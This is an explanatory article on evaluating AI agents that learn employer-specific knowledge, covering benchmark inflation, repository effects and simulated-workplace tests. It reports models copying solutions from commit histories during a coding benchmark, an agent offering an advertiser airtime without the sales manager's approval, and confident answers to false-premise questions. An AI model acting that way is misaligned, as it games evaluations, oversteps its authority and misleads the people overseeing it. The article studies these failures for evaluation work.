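# Overseeing AI Agents Whose Skill Comes from One Employer's Workplace

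## How an agent's skill becomes tied to one employer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a database or a company's chat system. Some agents keep some of what they learn from one job to the next. After some months inside a single organization, such an agent has learned a good deal that its developer never taught it, such as which database table stopped being updated two years ago, what the finance team means by "closed", and who has to approve a change late on a Friday. Researchers call this continual learning, a lasting change in an agent's behavior that comes from what it encounters after deployment.

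Some of that learning produces general skill, the competence an agent would show in any organization. The rest produces local skill, which depends on the facts and habits of one organization and which the agent loses when it moves elsewhere. Writing a correct database query takes general skill, while knowing that one company's refunds table counts some refunds twice is local skill. Anyone with a decent exam can test the agent's queries, but perhaps only a dozen people can judge whether it is right about the refunds table, and they all work for the company.

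### The same problem with human workers

Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) distinguishes between general and specific on-the-job training. General training is useful in many firms besides the one that provides it. A machinist trained in the army is useful to a steel mill or an aircraft maker, and a doctor who interns at one hospital can work at another. Specific training raises a worker's productivity more in the firm that provides it than in other firms. Becker's examples include the training of astronauts and fighter pilots, which had little use in civilian life, and familiarizing new employees with the organization.

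Let H be the rise in productivity that training brings at the firm that gave it, and E the rise it brings at other firms. Training is general if E is at least as large as H, specific if H is larger than E, and completely specific if E is zero. Becker thought that much on-the-job training lies between the extremes, and treated it as the sum of a completely general component and a completely specific one. For an agent, E is the gain in general skill and H minus E is the gain in local skill. If six months at a company raised an agent's success rate from 50 to 80 percent there, but only from 50 to 60 percent at comparable companies, then 10 points of the 30-point gain would be general and 20 would be local.

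Becker's analysis of who pays for training also matters for oversight. In a competitive labor market, a worker's wage depends on what other firms would offer. Completely specific training doesn't make the worker more valuable to other firms, so it doesn't raise the outside offer, however much the worker learns. Becker cites Alfred Marshall's extreme example of a head clerk whose knowledge of one business's people and affairs is worthless to any other business. If the clerk leaves, the business may lose several times the clerk's salary, but the clerk would probably not get half that salary elsewhere. A public benchmark, a standard test whose tasks come from no particular employer, plays roughly the same role for an agent as the outside offer does for the clerk.

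In *Understanding the Employment Relation*, Williamson, Wachter and Harris (1975) called jobs of this kind idiosyncratic, meaning that the worker builds up task-specific knowledge by doing the work. They argued that a newcomer with all the right qualifications is not equivalent to the person already in the post. Their analysis uses a framework that Oliver Williamson also set out in a book of the same year, and one part of that framework closely fits the agent's case. As Englander summarizes the book in *Technology and Oliver Williamson's economics*, information is "impacted" when one party to a deal knows the relevant circumstances and others cannot discover them without cost. Williamson said this can happen because the party who knows refuses to tell, or cannot tell despite best efforts, since people cannot put all of their working knowledge into words. In-house codes such as product numbers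 and occupational jargon pack a lot of meaning into few symbols, which helps insiders who know the organization's conventions but hinders everyone else.

Employers have to judge outside candidates by what they can observe. *Paying More to Get Less* compares outside hires with people who move into the same jobs from within a firm. It starts from the hypothesis that outside hires have more experience and education and cost more, but do the job worse at first. An agent with excellent public scores but no experience in the employer's workplace would be in much the same position.

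How much of a skill is specific to one firm remains open to dispute. Williamson's example was that a typist or a physician can take a deepening skill to another employer, while knowledge of one firm's filing system may be useless elsewhere. McMaster and White (2013), in *An investigation of Oliver Williamson’s analysis of the division of labour*, tested the wider theory against a British household survey, and their results fitted industry-specific skills better than firm-specific ones. They concede that their measures were proxies, and they studied people rather than AI agents. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that everything an agent learns at one bank is specific to that bank, since other banks may work the same way.

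Agents differ from employees in one way that helps the overseer. Becker observed that a skill automatically belongs to the person who has it, since nobody can use it without that person's permission. An agent's learning is stored in files and numbers that some company controls, and the company can copy them, delete them or restore last month's version. The employer can therefore often do something that was impossible with Marshall's clerk, which is to have the agent work for a week with all memory of the business removed and see what that memory was worth. How easily the employer can do this depends on where the learning is stored.

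### Where the learning sits

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), distinguish three levels of continual learning by the thing that changes.

Within a session, an agent accumulates information over the turns of one conversation or job, and it loses that information when the session ends. For example, if an engineer mentions that a server is off limits, the agent avoids it for the rest of that session.

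At the level of storage, the agent can keep information outside the model, which stays the same. One form of storage is a memory store, the collection of notes that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. Another is a context file, a text file such as AGENTS.md that explains how a particular codebase or workflow works. People write some context files and agents write others.

At the level of parameters, experience changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this kind of learning after deployment as still under research, whereas learning within a session and memory features are already in wide use.

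A person can read what an agent has learned within a session, if somebody kept the transcript, and can read its stored notes one by one. Researchers can recover some of what a model's weights encode, but they cannot produce a list of the rules an agent learned in a given month. For an overseer, this is probably the most important difference between the levels, and it gives an employer a reason to prefer agents that learn by writing things down, at least where the two methods work about equally well.

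The levels also combine. An agent might keep notes all quarter while its employer uses the quarter's finished work to retrain the model, making it unclear which of the two improved the agent. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, poses three questions about any learning method: when the learning happens, what drives it, and where the new capability accumulates. In the classical research, it always accumulated in the model's parameters, but recent methods for agents often put it elsewhere. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, offers a practical way to locate an improvement, which is to clear the context, remove the stored records or restore the old weights, and see whether the improvement survives.

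*Continual Learning Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI that improves with experience, defines what it tests as a system, meaning a model together with whatever mechanism it learns by. An evaluator who examines only the model is therefore not examining the whole agent at work in the accounts department. Pacchiardi and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety testing. They argue that developers and testers mostly assess a system once, at release, as if it were frozen, and so miss later changes, including weakened safeguards or improvement in one domain at the expense of others. They propose evaluating the whole course of an agent's behavior as it learns.

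### A payments company and its 300 notes

A hypothetical company that moves money between shops and banks rents a model from a large developer. For six months, an agent running on this model has fixed bugs, reconciled accounts and prepared software releases. The model's weights have not changed in that time, but the agent has written 300 notes in its memory store about ledger codes, deployment rules and team jargon.

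*Routed Continual Learning* (2026) gives an example of such notes. Its prompt instructs a language model to review a finished task and extract at most three items, each with a title, a description of when to use it and when not to, and one to three sentences of content. At the payments company, one note might be titled "Refunds awaiting bank confirmation" and apply whenever the agent reconciles refunds. It would record that code 4417 holds refunds the partner bank has not yet confirmed, and that the agent should never net them against code 4410. Another note might warn against releasing changes to the settlement service before the nightly reconciliation has finished. A third might record that the risk team calls a payment "parked" when it is on hold for review, while the support team uses the same word for payments that have failed.

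The prompt in *Routed Continual Learning* also forbids task-specific names, identifiers and literal values, because the notes are supposed to generalize to similar tasks. Employers will often want notes that include these details. Without its codes, the refund note would only advise care with unconfirmed refunds, which any accountant could have advised. The rule pushes a memory store towards general skill, but the payments company benefits most from the details the rule forbids.

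An auditor could read 300 notes of about 50 words each, some 15,000 words in total, in an hour or two. But the auditor would have to ask an insider whether 4417 is the right code, whether the partner bank changed its procedure in April, and whether the agent inferred the deployment rule from one bad night, because the notes don't show any of this.

### Who oversees the agent, and what outsiders lack

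Four parties help oversee the agent. The employer, here the payments company, sets the work, runs the systems and employs the insiders. The model developer trained the model, tested it before release and holds its weights, but usually doesn't know what a ledger code means at a particular customer. An outside evaluator is a tester or auditor from outside the organization, who may have examined fifty agents without ever seeing this ledger. A regulator is an outside evaluator with the legal power to demand records, but is no better able to interpret them than other outside evaluators.

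To begin with, the outsiders lack representative tasks, meaning a sample of the work the company gives the agent, in roughly its real proportions. An evaluator can write accounting problems, but most would not think to include a refund that a partner bank confirms two days late. At this company, such refunds might take up a fifth of the agent's time.

Even if the company hands over 200 real tasks, the evaluator still needs the correct answers. Two ledger entries can both balance and look like sound bookkeeping when only one follows the company's own rule.

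The evaluator also needs the agent's learned state, meaning its memory store, context files and any changed weights, as they were on the day in question. Without it, the evaluator is testing a newcomer, which cannot stand in for the incumbent if Williamson and colleagues are right. Even with a copy of the notes, the test may go wrong because many notes refer to systems that the evaluator cannot log into. For example, an agent cannot act on a reminder to check the settlement dashboard if it has no access to that dashboard during the test.

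Both of Williamson's reasons for impacted information apply here. The company may refuse to share its tasks and notes because they contain customer data or security details, or because a bad result would embarrass it. For the correct answers, the more common problem may be that the company is unable to provide them. Insiders often recognize a breach of a rule they couldn't have stated beforehand, and some rules aren't written in any document, as engineers at Meta found with their own code. A regulator's powers help much more against refusal than against inability. A regulator who demands "all documentation" from the payments company may get everything that exists and still be unable to judge whether a refund was correct.

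Becker counted even what a firm learns about its employees' abilities as a specific investment, as long as other firms do not learn it too. The payments company's record of where its agent fails is this kind of knowledge, and outsiders will see it only if the company chooses or is required to share it.

How much this handicaps an outsider depends on the job, because most work mixes general and local skill. Suppose a bug makes some refunds post twice. To fix it, the agent needs general skill to read code, trace data through several services and write a patch. It also has to understand how refunds pass between shops and banks, which is probably much the same at every payments company. Finally, it has to know about code 4417 and about waiting for the nightly reconciliation. An outside evaluator could judge the programming alone and the handling of refunds with help from a specialist at another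 payments firm, and would need an insider only for the codes and the timing. Translating a help page may need almost no local skill, while closing the month's books may need mostly local skill. Even when the local part of a job is small, a mistake in it can matter a lot. The patch may be nine-tenths ordinary programming, but if it posts the refunds to 4410, the company's books are wrong.

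## Deciding what public benchmark scores say about one workplace

Before the payments company rents a model, somebody there will probably look at a leaderboard. For most coding-agent leaderboards, a tester gives the agent a copy of a codebase and a description of a change, the agent writes a patch, and automated tests check whether the patch works. The score is the percentage of tasks that pass. If one model scores 60 and another 40 under the same conditions, a buyer can reasonably infer that the first is better at turning a clear description into working code, at least in projects like the ones tested, but not that it will post refunds to the right ledger code.

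### Why a model does worse at work than on the board

A public score may be too high to begin with. If a model's training data included the benchmark's tasks or their solutions, a problem researchers call contamination, the model can answer partly from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave contamination as a reason for abandoning a set of 500 coding tasks the company had helped create. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports that OpenAI's audit found leading models could reproduce details of solutions word for word when given only a task's identifier.

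A model can also lack knowledge the workplace requires even when its benchmark score is valid. A model that got its score without having seen any of the tasks before still wouldn't know the payments company's ledger codes.

People often confuse these two gaps because both make a model do worse at a company than its public score suggests. Suppose a model scores 60 percent on public tasks, 48 percent on equally hard unpublished tasks, and 30 percent on the payments company's own tasks, which are no harder as programming. Inflation accounts for 12 points of the drop and missing local knowledge for 18. The buyer should discount the 12 points, since they never reflected real skill, but the agent may recover some of the 18 as it learns the company's rules. A model that scored 60, 58 and 30 would show the same total drop, but nearly all of it would come from missing knowledge that the company could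 supply.

### Code from 18 startups

The well-known benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro* includes unpublished company code. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built its 1,865 tasks from the histories of 41 codebases. They released 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects and withheld 858 from 12 others. The remaining 276, called the commercial set, come from 18 proprietary codebases that the researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, obtained from startups. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. To solve a task, a patch must pass new tests that the old code failed, without breaking tests that the old code passed.

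Models did worse on the startups' code from the beginning. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, lists GPT-5 at 23.1 percent on the public tasks and 14.9 percent on the commercial ones in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 at 22.7 and 17.8 percent. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 now leads the public board with 61.5 percent, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 59.1. It also led the commercial board, with 51.5 percent, when Morph, a vendor of tools for coding agents, copied out that board in September 2026. That is nearly three times the best commercial score of a year earlier, although Scale also changed the software around the models during that year.

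Neither board lists newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Developers publish scores from their own agent software, and Morph lists one of 89.9 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, but these scores aren't directly comparable with the boards' scores. GPT-5.2 Codex, for example, scored 56.4 percent with its developer's setup and 41.0 percent with Scale's.

The commercial set is a weak test of how an agent copes with an unfamiliar employer, because the way Deng and colleagues prepared the tasks gives the agent much of the local knowledge. For each task, people wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements based on the tests, and where necessary they named the functions and classes that the tests expect. They had a good reason, since a correct patch could otherwise fail for choosing a different function name. But if the payments company's refund bug were in the set, the requirements would probably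 spell out the rule about codes 4417 and 4410, and the agent would need little more than general skill to fix it.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether a model can carry out a change after receiving significant detail, and that a version without the requirements might be interesting. A commercial score of 51.5 percent means an agent solved about half the tasks in unfamiliar code when given the requirements. An employer who writes careful specifications will come closer to those conditions than one who writes "refunds look off again, please fix before close."

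*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) uses requests closer to that last sort. They sound like a colleague talking and often leave out the file to change, the exact interface and the edge cases, so the agent has to recover the missing context from the files in its workspace. This makes the tasks harder and more realistic, but the benchmark still can't test whether an agent follows a rule that the finance team has never written down.

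In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken and withdrew the company's earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. Some tests required details missing from the task description, so a working patch could fail, while others checked too little and could pass an incomplete patch. OpenAI's percentages match a total of 731, the number of public tasks, so the fault rate in the commercial set is uncertain. Scale released a second version of the public set in September with 642 validated tasks, according to Morph.

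### Calculating the gap between public and private scores

Jarmak gives a formula for inflation, where *m* is a model:

inflation gap(*m*) = score(*m*, public) − score(*m*, matched control)

A matched control is a set of unpublished tasks that resemble the public ones in whatever makes them hard, such as programming language, codebase size, patch length and how much the agent has to search before it can edit anything. The evaluator must run both sets with the same agent software, prompts, tools and retry rules.

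With the commercial set as a rough control, GPT-5.4 scores 59.1 on the public set and 43.4 on the commercial one, a gap of 15.7 points. Scale reports 95 percent margins of error of 3.56 points for the public score and 6.03 for the commercial one. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(3.56² + 6.03²), or about 7.0 points, so the gap could plausibly be from 9 to 23 points. The same calculation works for the four models that Scale ran with the same agent software on both leaderboards.

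| Model | Public (%) | Commercial (%) | Gap, with 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6's gap might be zero, while GPT-5.4's almost certainly isn't. GPT-5.4's gap is not necessarily all inflation, though, because the startup tasks may be harder. The 858 unpublished open-source tasks would make a better control, since Deng and colleagues chose them to mirror the public set, but Scale doesn't publish scores on them.

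Even a perfect control wouldn't isolate the effect of training data. Jarmak points out that the gap also includes the effects of familiarity with well-known projects and of developers repeatedly adjusting an agent and keeping whatever raises its public score. Agents can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Morph cites a bug report in which Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 21 of 100 tasks. The maintainers of the agent program used in those tasks have since closed the report, and Scale hasn't published which version of the program produced its scores.

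Comparing older rows across the boards can lead to a worse mistake. GPT-5's public score is now 41.8 percent, from a run at high reasoning effort with up to 250 turns and no cost cap, but its commercial score is still the 14.9 percent from September 2025. The gap between the two scores has grown from 8.2 points to 26.9 since then, entirely because of how Scale ran the public tasks.

There is also no standard amount to subtract from a public score. Jarmak describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues rebuilt a school arithmetic benchmark with fresh problems. Some models lost up to eight points, while many leading ones lost little, so a buyer needs the gap for the specific model being considered. Jarmak also warns that the gap doesn't show how a model will do on the buyer's own repositories. For the payments company, GPT-5.4's 15.7-point gap is a reason to start from 43 percent instead of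 59, before accounting for the effect of not knowing the ledger codes.

### How much depends on the repository

A model's average score across many codebases may not reflect how well it does on any one of them. Scale Labs reports that on some repositories in SWE-Bench Pro, every model solved fewer than 10 percent of the tasks, while on others some models solved more than half. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project merges or closes, to see whether a similar pattern appears in everyday use.

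The data cover pull requests that five coding agents opened in public GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Russo's main measure is how long each one stayed open before a person or an automated rule merged or closed it. A multilevel model splits the variation in these times into variance between repositories, τ², and variance among pull requests in the same repository, σ². The share between repositories is τ² / (τ² + σ²). In Russo's illustration, three pull requests in one repository stay open for 1, 2 and 4 hours, and three in another stay open for 20, 40 and 80 hours. The times are equally spread within each repository on a logarithmic scale, but the typical times differ by a factor of twenty, so most of the variance is between the two repositories.

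For agents' pull requests in 392 real repositories, differences between repositories accounted for 39 percent of the variation (95 percent confidence interval, 24 to 52 percent), and differences within repositories accounted for the rest. Russo estimated this split after adjusting for the size and type of the change, which agent made it, and the repository's popularity, language, size and age, among other things.

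Repositories also differ for human contributors, so Russo compared agents with people in 280 of the same repositories. The variance between repositories was 1.09 for agents and 0.62 for people, a ratio of 1.76 (95 percent confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). The variance within repositories was smaller for agents (2.53) than for people (3.00). For waits of several hours, an agent's typical wait is about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average as in an average one, while a person's is about 2.2 times as long. A vendor's average merge time is therefore a poorer guide to one employer than the average for human contributors would be.

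A vendor's merge rate may also depend on whether anybody read the changes. In Russo's wider dataset, 57.7 percent of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes. Among resolved pull requests in the matched repositories, 9.6 percent of agents' and 2.9 percent of people's were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. A quick merge could mean that the patch was obviously fine, or that the developer who launched the agent also controlled the repository and merged the patch themselves, and the records don't show which.

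The study has limits that matter to an employer. It measures waiting time, which doesn't show whether the work was correct, and because it is observational, it cannot establish why repositories differ. Most of the repositories received pull requests from only one of the five agents, which makes it hard to separate the agent's effect from the repository's. Agents' pull requests also varied more in size between repositories than people's did, and size is set before review, so part of the contrast with people may arise before review. Removing a single repository lowered the share from 0.39 to 0.31. Whether a project had a context file for agents explained almost none of the variance. All the data come from public projects with more than 100 stars and from agents of early 2025, so results may differ for private company code.

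Russo hypothesizes that a trial in the target repository would predict later problems, such as reverted or abandoned changes, better than a benchmark score would. The results make that plausible, but Russo didn't test it.

### Matching a benchmark to completed changes

A buyer can at least choose public tasks that resemble the work it plans to hand over. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) compared 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks and ran six agent configurations on each task. They describe each task by three properties of its reference solution. Spread is how widely the change reaches across files and directories. Novelty is added lines as a share of all added and deleted lines, so a patch that adds 60 lines and deletes 20 scores 0.75. Centrality combines how much other code is connected to the changed parts, how often developers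 have recently edited them, and how large and complex they are.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three properties, even pairs with the same label. FeatBench and FeatureBench are both labeled as tests of building new features. FeatBench uses changes made inside existing functions, whereas FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines of working code and the agent must restore the missing behavior. If the payments company's engineers spend most of their time modifying an old settlement service, the FeatBench score is probably more useful.

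In all six configurations, successful runs tended to involve changes with lower Spread and Centrality. The associations were modest, between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association, and Shayanfar and colleagues caution against using them to predict individual results. Still, a company whose typical change touches a heavily shared module has some reason to expect results below the headline score.

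They advise starting from completed changes. A team collects the original requests, the code as it stood before each change, the accepted patches, the tests, and a record of what the developers knew when they started. It computes the same profile for these changes as for the candidate benchmarks, on a common scale, and looks for work that no benchmark covers. Changes with missing requests or tests should stay on the list as gaps, because dropping them could make the evaluation easier than the real job. The team then runs the complete configuration it plans to use, including the agent software, instructions and limits, and inspects patches that are unusually large or small.

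Teams should also compare how much information the agent gets in each benchmark with how much their own engineers would give it. A benchmark that supplies function signatures suits a company that normally designs the interface before delegating the work, but it leaves out a large part of the task for a company that passes on only a customer's complaint.

The profile describes the shape of a change but not its meaning. A patch that posts refunds to 4417 and one that wrongly posts them to 4410 can touch the same file and the same number of lines, which would give them identical profiles. Shayanfar and colleagues acknowledge that similar profiles don't establish similar requirements or domain knowledge, and they haven't yet tried their procedure inside a company.

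### Using scores to shortlist

A low public score is more informative to an employer than a high one. An agent that often fails when it has been told exactly what to build is unlikely to do better when it must also discover the company's rules. A high score is evidence only of general skill. Suppose one model writes sound code 90 percent of the time and applies the company's rules correctly 60 percent of the time, while the figures for a second model are 80 and 75 percent. A public benchmark would rank the first model higher, but if the two kinds of error are independent, the first completes 54 percent of jobs correctly and the second completes 60 percent.

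It is therefore sensible to use public scores only to rule candidates out, and to approve one only on results from the organization's own work. The scores should come from the same agent software under the same limits, on unpublished code where such scores exist, and preferably on tasks that resemble the employer's. Candidates whose margins overlap should all stay on the list. On Scale's commercial board, that would keep GPT-5.4, at 43.4 ± 6.0, alongside Muse Spark 1.1, at 51.5 ± 5.5, and drop GPT-5.2, at 23.8 ± 5.1. Checking for overlap is a crude test, but it errs towards keeping weaker candidates, which does little harm at this stage.

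The case for letting local results override public scores rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Jarmak calls the evidence for it the thinnest in that chapter of the book. The evidence is one company's benchmark, built from its own coding sessions, and one practitioner's account of a model that ranked near the 90th percentile in general reasoning but failed basic mortgage underwriting. Jarmak adds that a small private test with weak checks can be less informative than a mature public one, so an employer can't rely on a test of a dozen hastily chosen tickets.

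The rule applies to upgrades too. Suppose a new model scores ten points higher on a public leaderboard than the one the payments company has used for six months. Both models were scored without the 300 notes, which account for much of the current agent's usefulness. That lead would justify trying the new model with the existing notes on real refunds, while the current agent stays in use.

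## Testing how an agent learns a workplace it has never seen

The payments company can try a new model on its own refunds. An outside evaluator usually can't, but can invent a company, put a fresh agent to work there and see how well it learns the workplace. The evaluator knows the right answers because it wrote the company's rules. The test can show how good an agent is at working out things like code 4417, but not whether it is right about that code at the real company.

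### How to build an invented workplace

An evaluator might invent a payments firm with a shared drive, a ledger, a chat system and six employees, and start by writing its local rules. For example, refunds above 500 euros might wait for the treasury team's approval, unless the shop belongs to the firm's oldest client. The rules need to be arbitrary, because an agent that could guess them from a general knowledge of accounting wouldn't have to learn anything. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026), a test in which agents practice under unstated rules, checks for this by showing a model a rule's label and one example, without feedback. The rule qualifies only if the model fails to work out the hidden category.

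The tasks must also depend on one another. *Continual Learning Bench* sets three conditions. A newcomer's first attempts must fall well short of the best possible score, the tasks must share some structure that the agent can discover, and the early tasks must produce feedback that helps with later ones. An evaluator can't meet these conditions by stringing together tasks from an ordinary benchmark, because those tasks are designed to be independent.

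In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a way to make test tasks depend on what an agent learns from training tasks. They break a business workflow into small rules that a program can check, spread the rules over five training tasks, and recombine them in five test tasks. One training task might involve a company's practice of serving sponsors first, and another its practice of excluding blacklisted customers. A test task can then require both, although no training task combined them, so an agent that only copies earlier answers will fail.

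Language models usually play the colleagues. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei et al., 2026) presents Trainee-Bench, which is built around an office intern. The intern's colleagues hold information the agent needs and give it only when asked. One marketing manager is scripted to point the intern to a handbook if the intern asks about planning advertisements, and to volunteer nothing else.

Simulated people can spoil a test by talking too much or at the wrong moment. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets a simulated coworker act only when something the agent does reaches that coworker or when the script calls for it. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, however fast the model runs, and the evaluators discard any run in which a scripted event didn't happen as written.

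Finally, the evaluator needs a sequence of days, with the agent's memory carried over and at least one rule that changes along the way. In one task from *Continual Learning Bench*, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Many systems held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. An agent that did this at work would keep following the partner bank's old refund procedure after the bank changed it.

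### An intern's second day

Trainee-Bench has 181 task templates, such as auditing transactions or planning a team event, which a program fills with random names, files and numbers. In the main test, an agent works through 50 scenarios of two to six tasks each, with deadlines. GLM-5 did best of the ten models, completing 45 percent of tasks, followed by Gemini-3-Flash with 35 percent. Some tasks lead to others, as when a manager announces a new assignment during a meeting. But the agent rarely has to learn something in one task to succeed at the next, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios lack complex causal dependencies.

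A separate test of learning used 50 two-day scenarios. The second day repeats the first day's types of task with new details. In between, a simulated mentor tells the agent what it missed, for instance that it should have asked HR who maintains the website, and the agent writes down lessons for the next day. The average share of checkpoints passed fell from 0.42 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models did worse on easy tasks, by 0.11 and 0.12 respectively, and slightly better on hard ones, by 0.04 and 0.03.

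Fu and colleagues explain that a lesson about one missed step doesn't help when the agent gets a different step wrong the next day. Agents also made fewer mistakes on easy tasks, so they had few lessons, and some of those lessons may have misled them.

This is weak evidence that experience makes agents worse. Both models are now old, the experiment used a single learning method, and the reported scores have no margins of error. Fu and colleagues also compared the second day with the first, but a second day without the lessons would have been a better comparison. Day 2 depends on Day 1 only in that the feedback could help, so an agent that forgot everything overnight could still pass.

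An evaluator can easily mistake a lack of general skill for a failure to learn, as a further experiment shows. When people gave GPT-4o hints on a subset of hard tasks, its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, while learning from its own experience added only 0.04. But one of the hints was to treat the choice of advertising channels as a knapsack problem, a textbook problem about choosing the best items within a limit. That isn't a fact about the company, and an agent that needs the hint would probably struggle with the same task anywhere.

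### First days and long histories

CoworkerBench puts an agent in 100 jobs for one simulated day each, across 60 occupations, with 482 simulated coworkers. The agent starts with a folder of material that any newcomer to the job would get, such as the firm's handbook. A judge model grades 566 checks on what the agent had to do or avoid. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, solved 84.0 percent of tasks at least once in three runs but only 50.0 percent in all three.

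Agents did far worse on checks that depended on other people's roles and authority than on checks that were hard for technical reasons. On average, they passed 69.7 percent of the former and 92.8 percent of the latter. Among the checks involving roles and authority, they passed only 61.3 percent of those that concerned discretion and fairness. In one task, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast displaces a show that an advertiser has paid for. In two of its three runs, Astra rebuilt the schedule correctly but offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it.

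Two results bear on how well an outsider can judge an agent without local knowledge. Across 15 models, a broad index of general capability correlated strongly with the pass rate on most checks (0.87) but only weakly with the pass rate on checks of whether the model kept confidences (0.30). The second figure rests on only 36 checks, but it suggests that a buyer can't tell from a public leaderboard whether a model will keep confidences. Barres and colleagues also asked five models to judge finished workdays without seeing the checks. Four of them objected to only 22 to 38 percent of the failed runs. In the advertiser case, the judges approved the two bad runs on all 30 readings, and in 19 of those they described the unauthorized offer and approved of it. An auditor who doesn't know who may offer airtime at a station could easily make the same mistake.

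Nothing in CoworkerBench carries over from one task to the next, because each task is set on a single day in a different small organization. The agent could have found every rule it needed in that day's material; the advertiser's contract, for example, was among its files. A high score is evidence that an agent behaves well on its first day in a workplace.

*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) generates companies with long histories, in which simulated employees delegate work, review it and keep records of promises and open decisions. One of them, Juniper Financial Modelling, has 12 employees and ran for 181 simulated days, during which its working files grew from 27 to 497. The benchmark has 406 tasks drawn from 23 such companies, with 4,836 grading criteria, and 71 experts gave feedback during its development. GPT-6 Astra met every required criterion on 74.4 percent of tasks, Grok-4.7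 on 58.4 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50.7 percent.

However, the agent under test took no part in this history. Each attempt begins in a fresh workspace, with the files as they stood when the task came up. Later tasks depend on what the organization did earlier, which the agent can read about, but not on anything the agent itself learned. OfficeTown shows that it is possible to run an invented company for six simulated months. The obvious next experiment is to keep one agent in the same job throughout and test it every few weeks. Wei and colleagues don't report such an experiment, and they say that checking their simulations against real professional practice is future work.

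*SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents look things up, which is easy to confuse with learning. It reenacts a research group's projects in 15 chat channels with about 3,000 messages, linked to 14 code repositories, and contains 140 standalone questions about them. The best system, Gemini 4 Argon running in the Antigravity agent software, scored 80.25 percent, and most scored below 66 percent. An agent that can find an answer in the chat history every time has less need to remember it, so an invented workplace meant to test memory should include some facts that are hard to look up again.

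SlackBench also has 48 questions that the agent should decline to answer, some because they rest on a false premise. On a quarter of these, GPT-6 Astra first gave a specific answer and only later mentioned that the answer belonged to a different question. The equivalent at the payments company would be an agent that confidently explains how to use a ledger code that doesn't exist.

### Tests where early tasks teach later ones

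GDPevo comes closer to measuring what an employer wants to know. It has 240 tasks in 24 groups, and the tasks in each group share one business environment, such as an employee database. Practice on the training tasks raised scores on the test tasks by up to 16.44 percentage points. The best agents that had practiced still scored far below the 91.6 percent that a fully informed agent would score.

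Agents learned most reliably when the feedback was worked answers, but those lessons were too specific to one group of tasks and could make the agents worse at others. Lessons they drew from the scores on their own attempts transferred better. Overly specific lessons may not matter much for a single employer, but they could if the agent later moves, for example, from refunds to payroll.

The size of these gains partly reflects the benchmark's design. Zhou and colleagues kept a group of tasks only if a trial agent improved by roughly 10 to 30 points after training and still finished below 80. The results therefore show that agents can learn rules of this sort, but they aren't an estimate of how much an agent would improve in an ordinary office. AI agents wrote and reviewed all the tasks, which let the team double the benchmark in two days. An evaluator could use the same method to replace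 an invented company once its rules have leaked into training data.

Strong agents can quickly learn a small fictional workplace. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a fictional company called SynergyCorp, where the player has to learn which actions suit characters with which traits. Over five scored rounds, Claude Code with Opus 5 reached an average best score of 90.3, close to the top human player's 91.2. Its average over all five rounds was 63.8, compared with 44.5 for the human. Agents learned which actions belonged together more easily than rules about timing. Most agents scored highest in the final round, so five rounds may be too few to show where their scores would level off.

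The best system in *Continual Learning Bench* did less well, achieving 25.4 percent of the possible improvement across six kinds of task. That system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history kept in context, beat systems with purpose-built memory. The two results aren't comparable in scale, but together they suggest that how well an agent learns depends heavily on the workplace. An evaluator should test an agent in several invented companies before generalizing about it.

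### Following an agent as it learns

All these tests are short. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running a learning agent for a long time and following its whole course, or "behavioral trajectory". They describe an agent at any moment by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests or telling the truth about mistakes).

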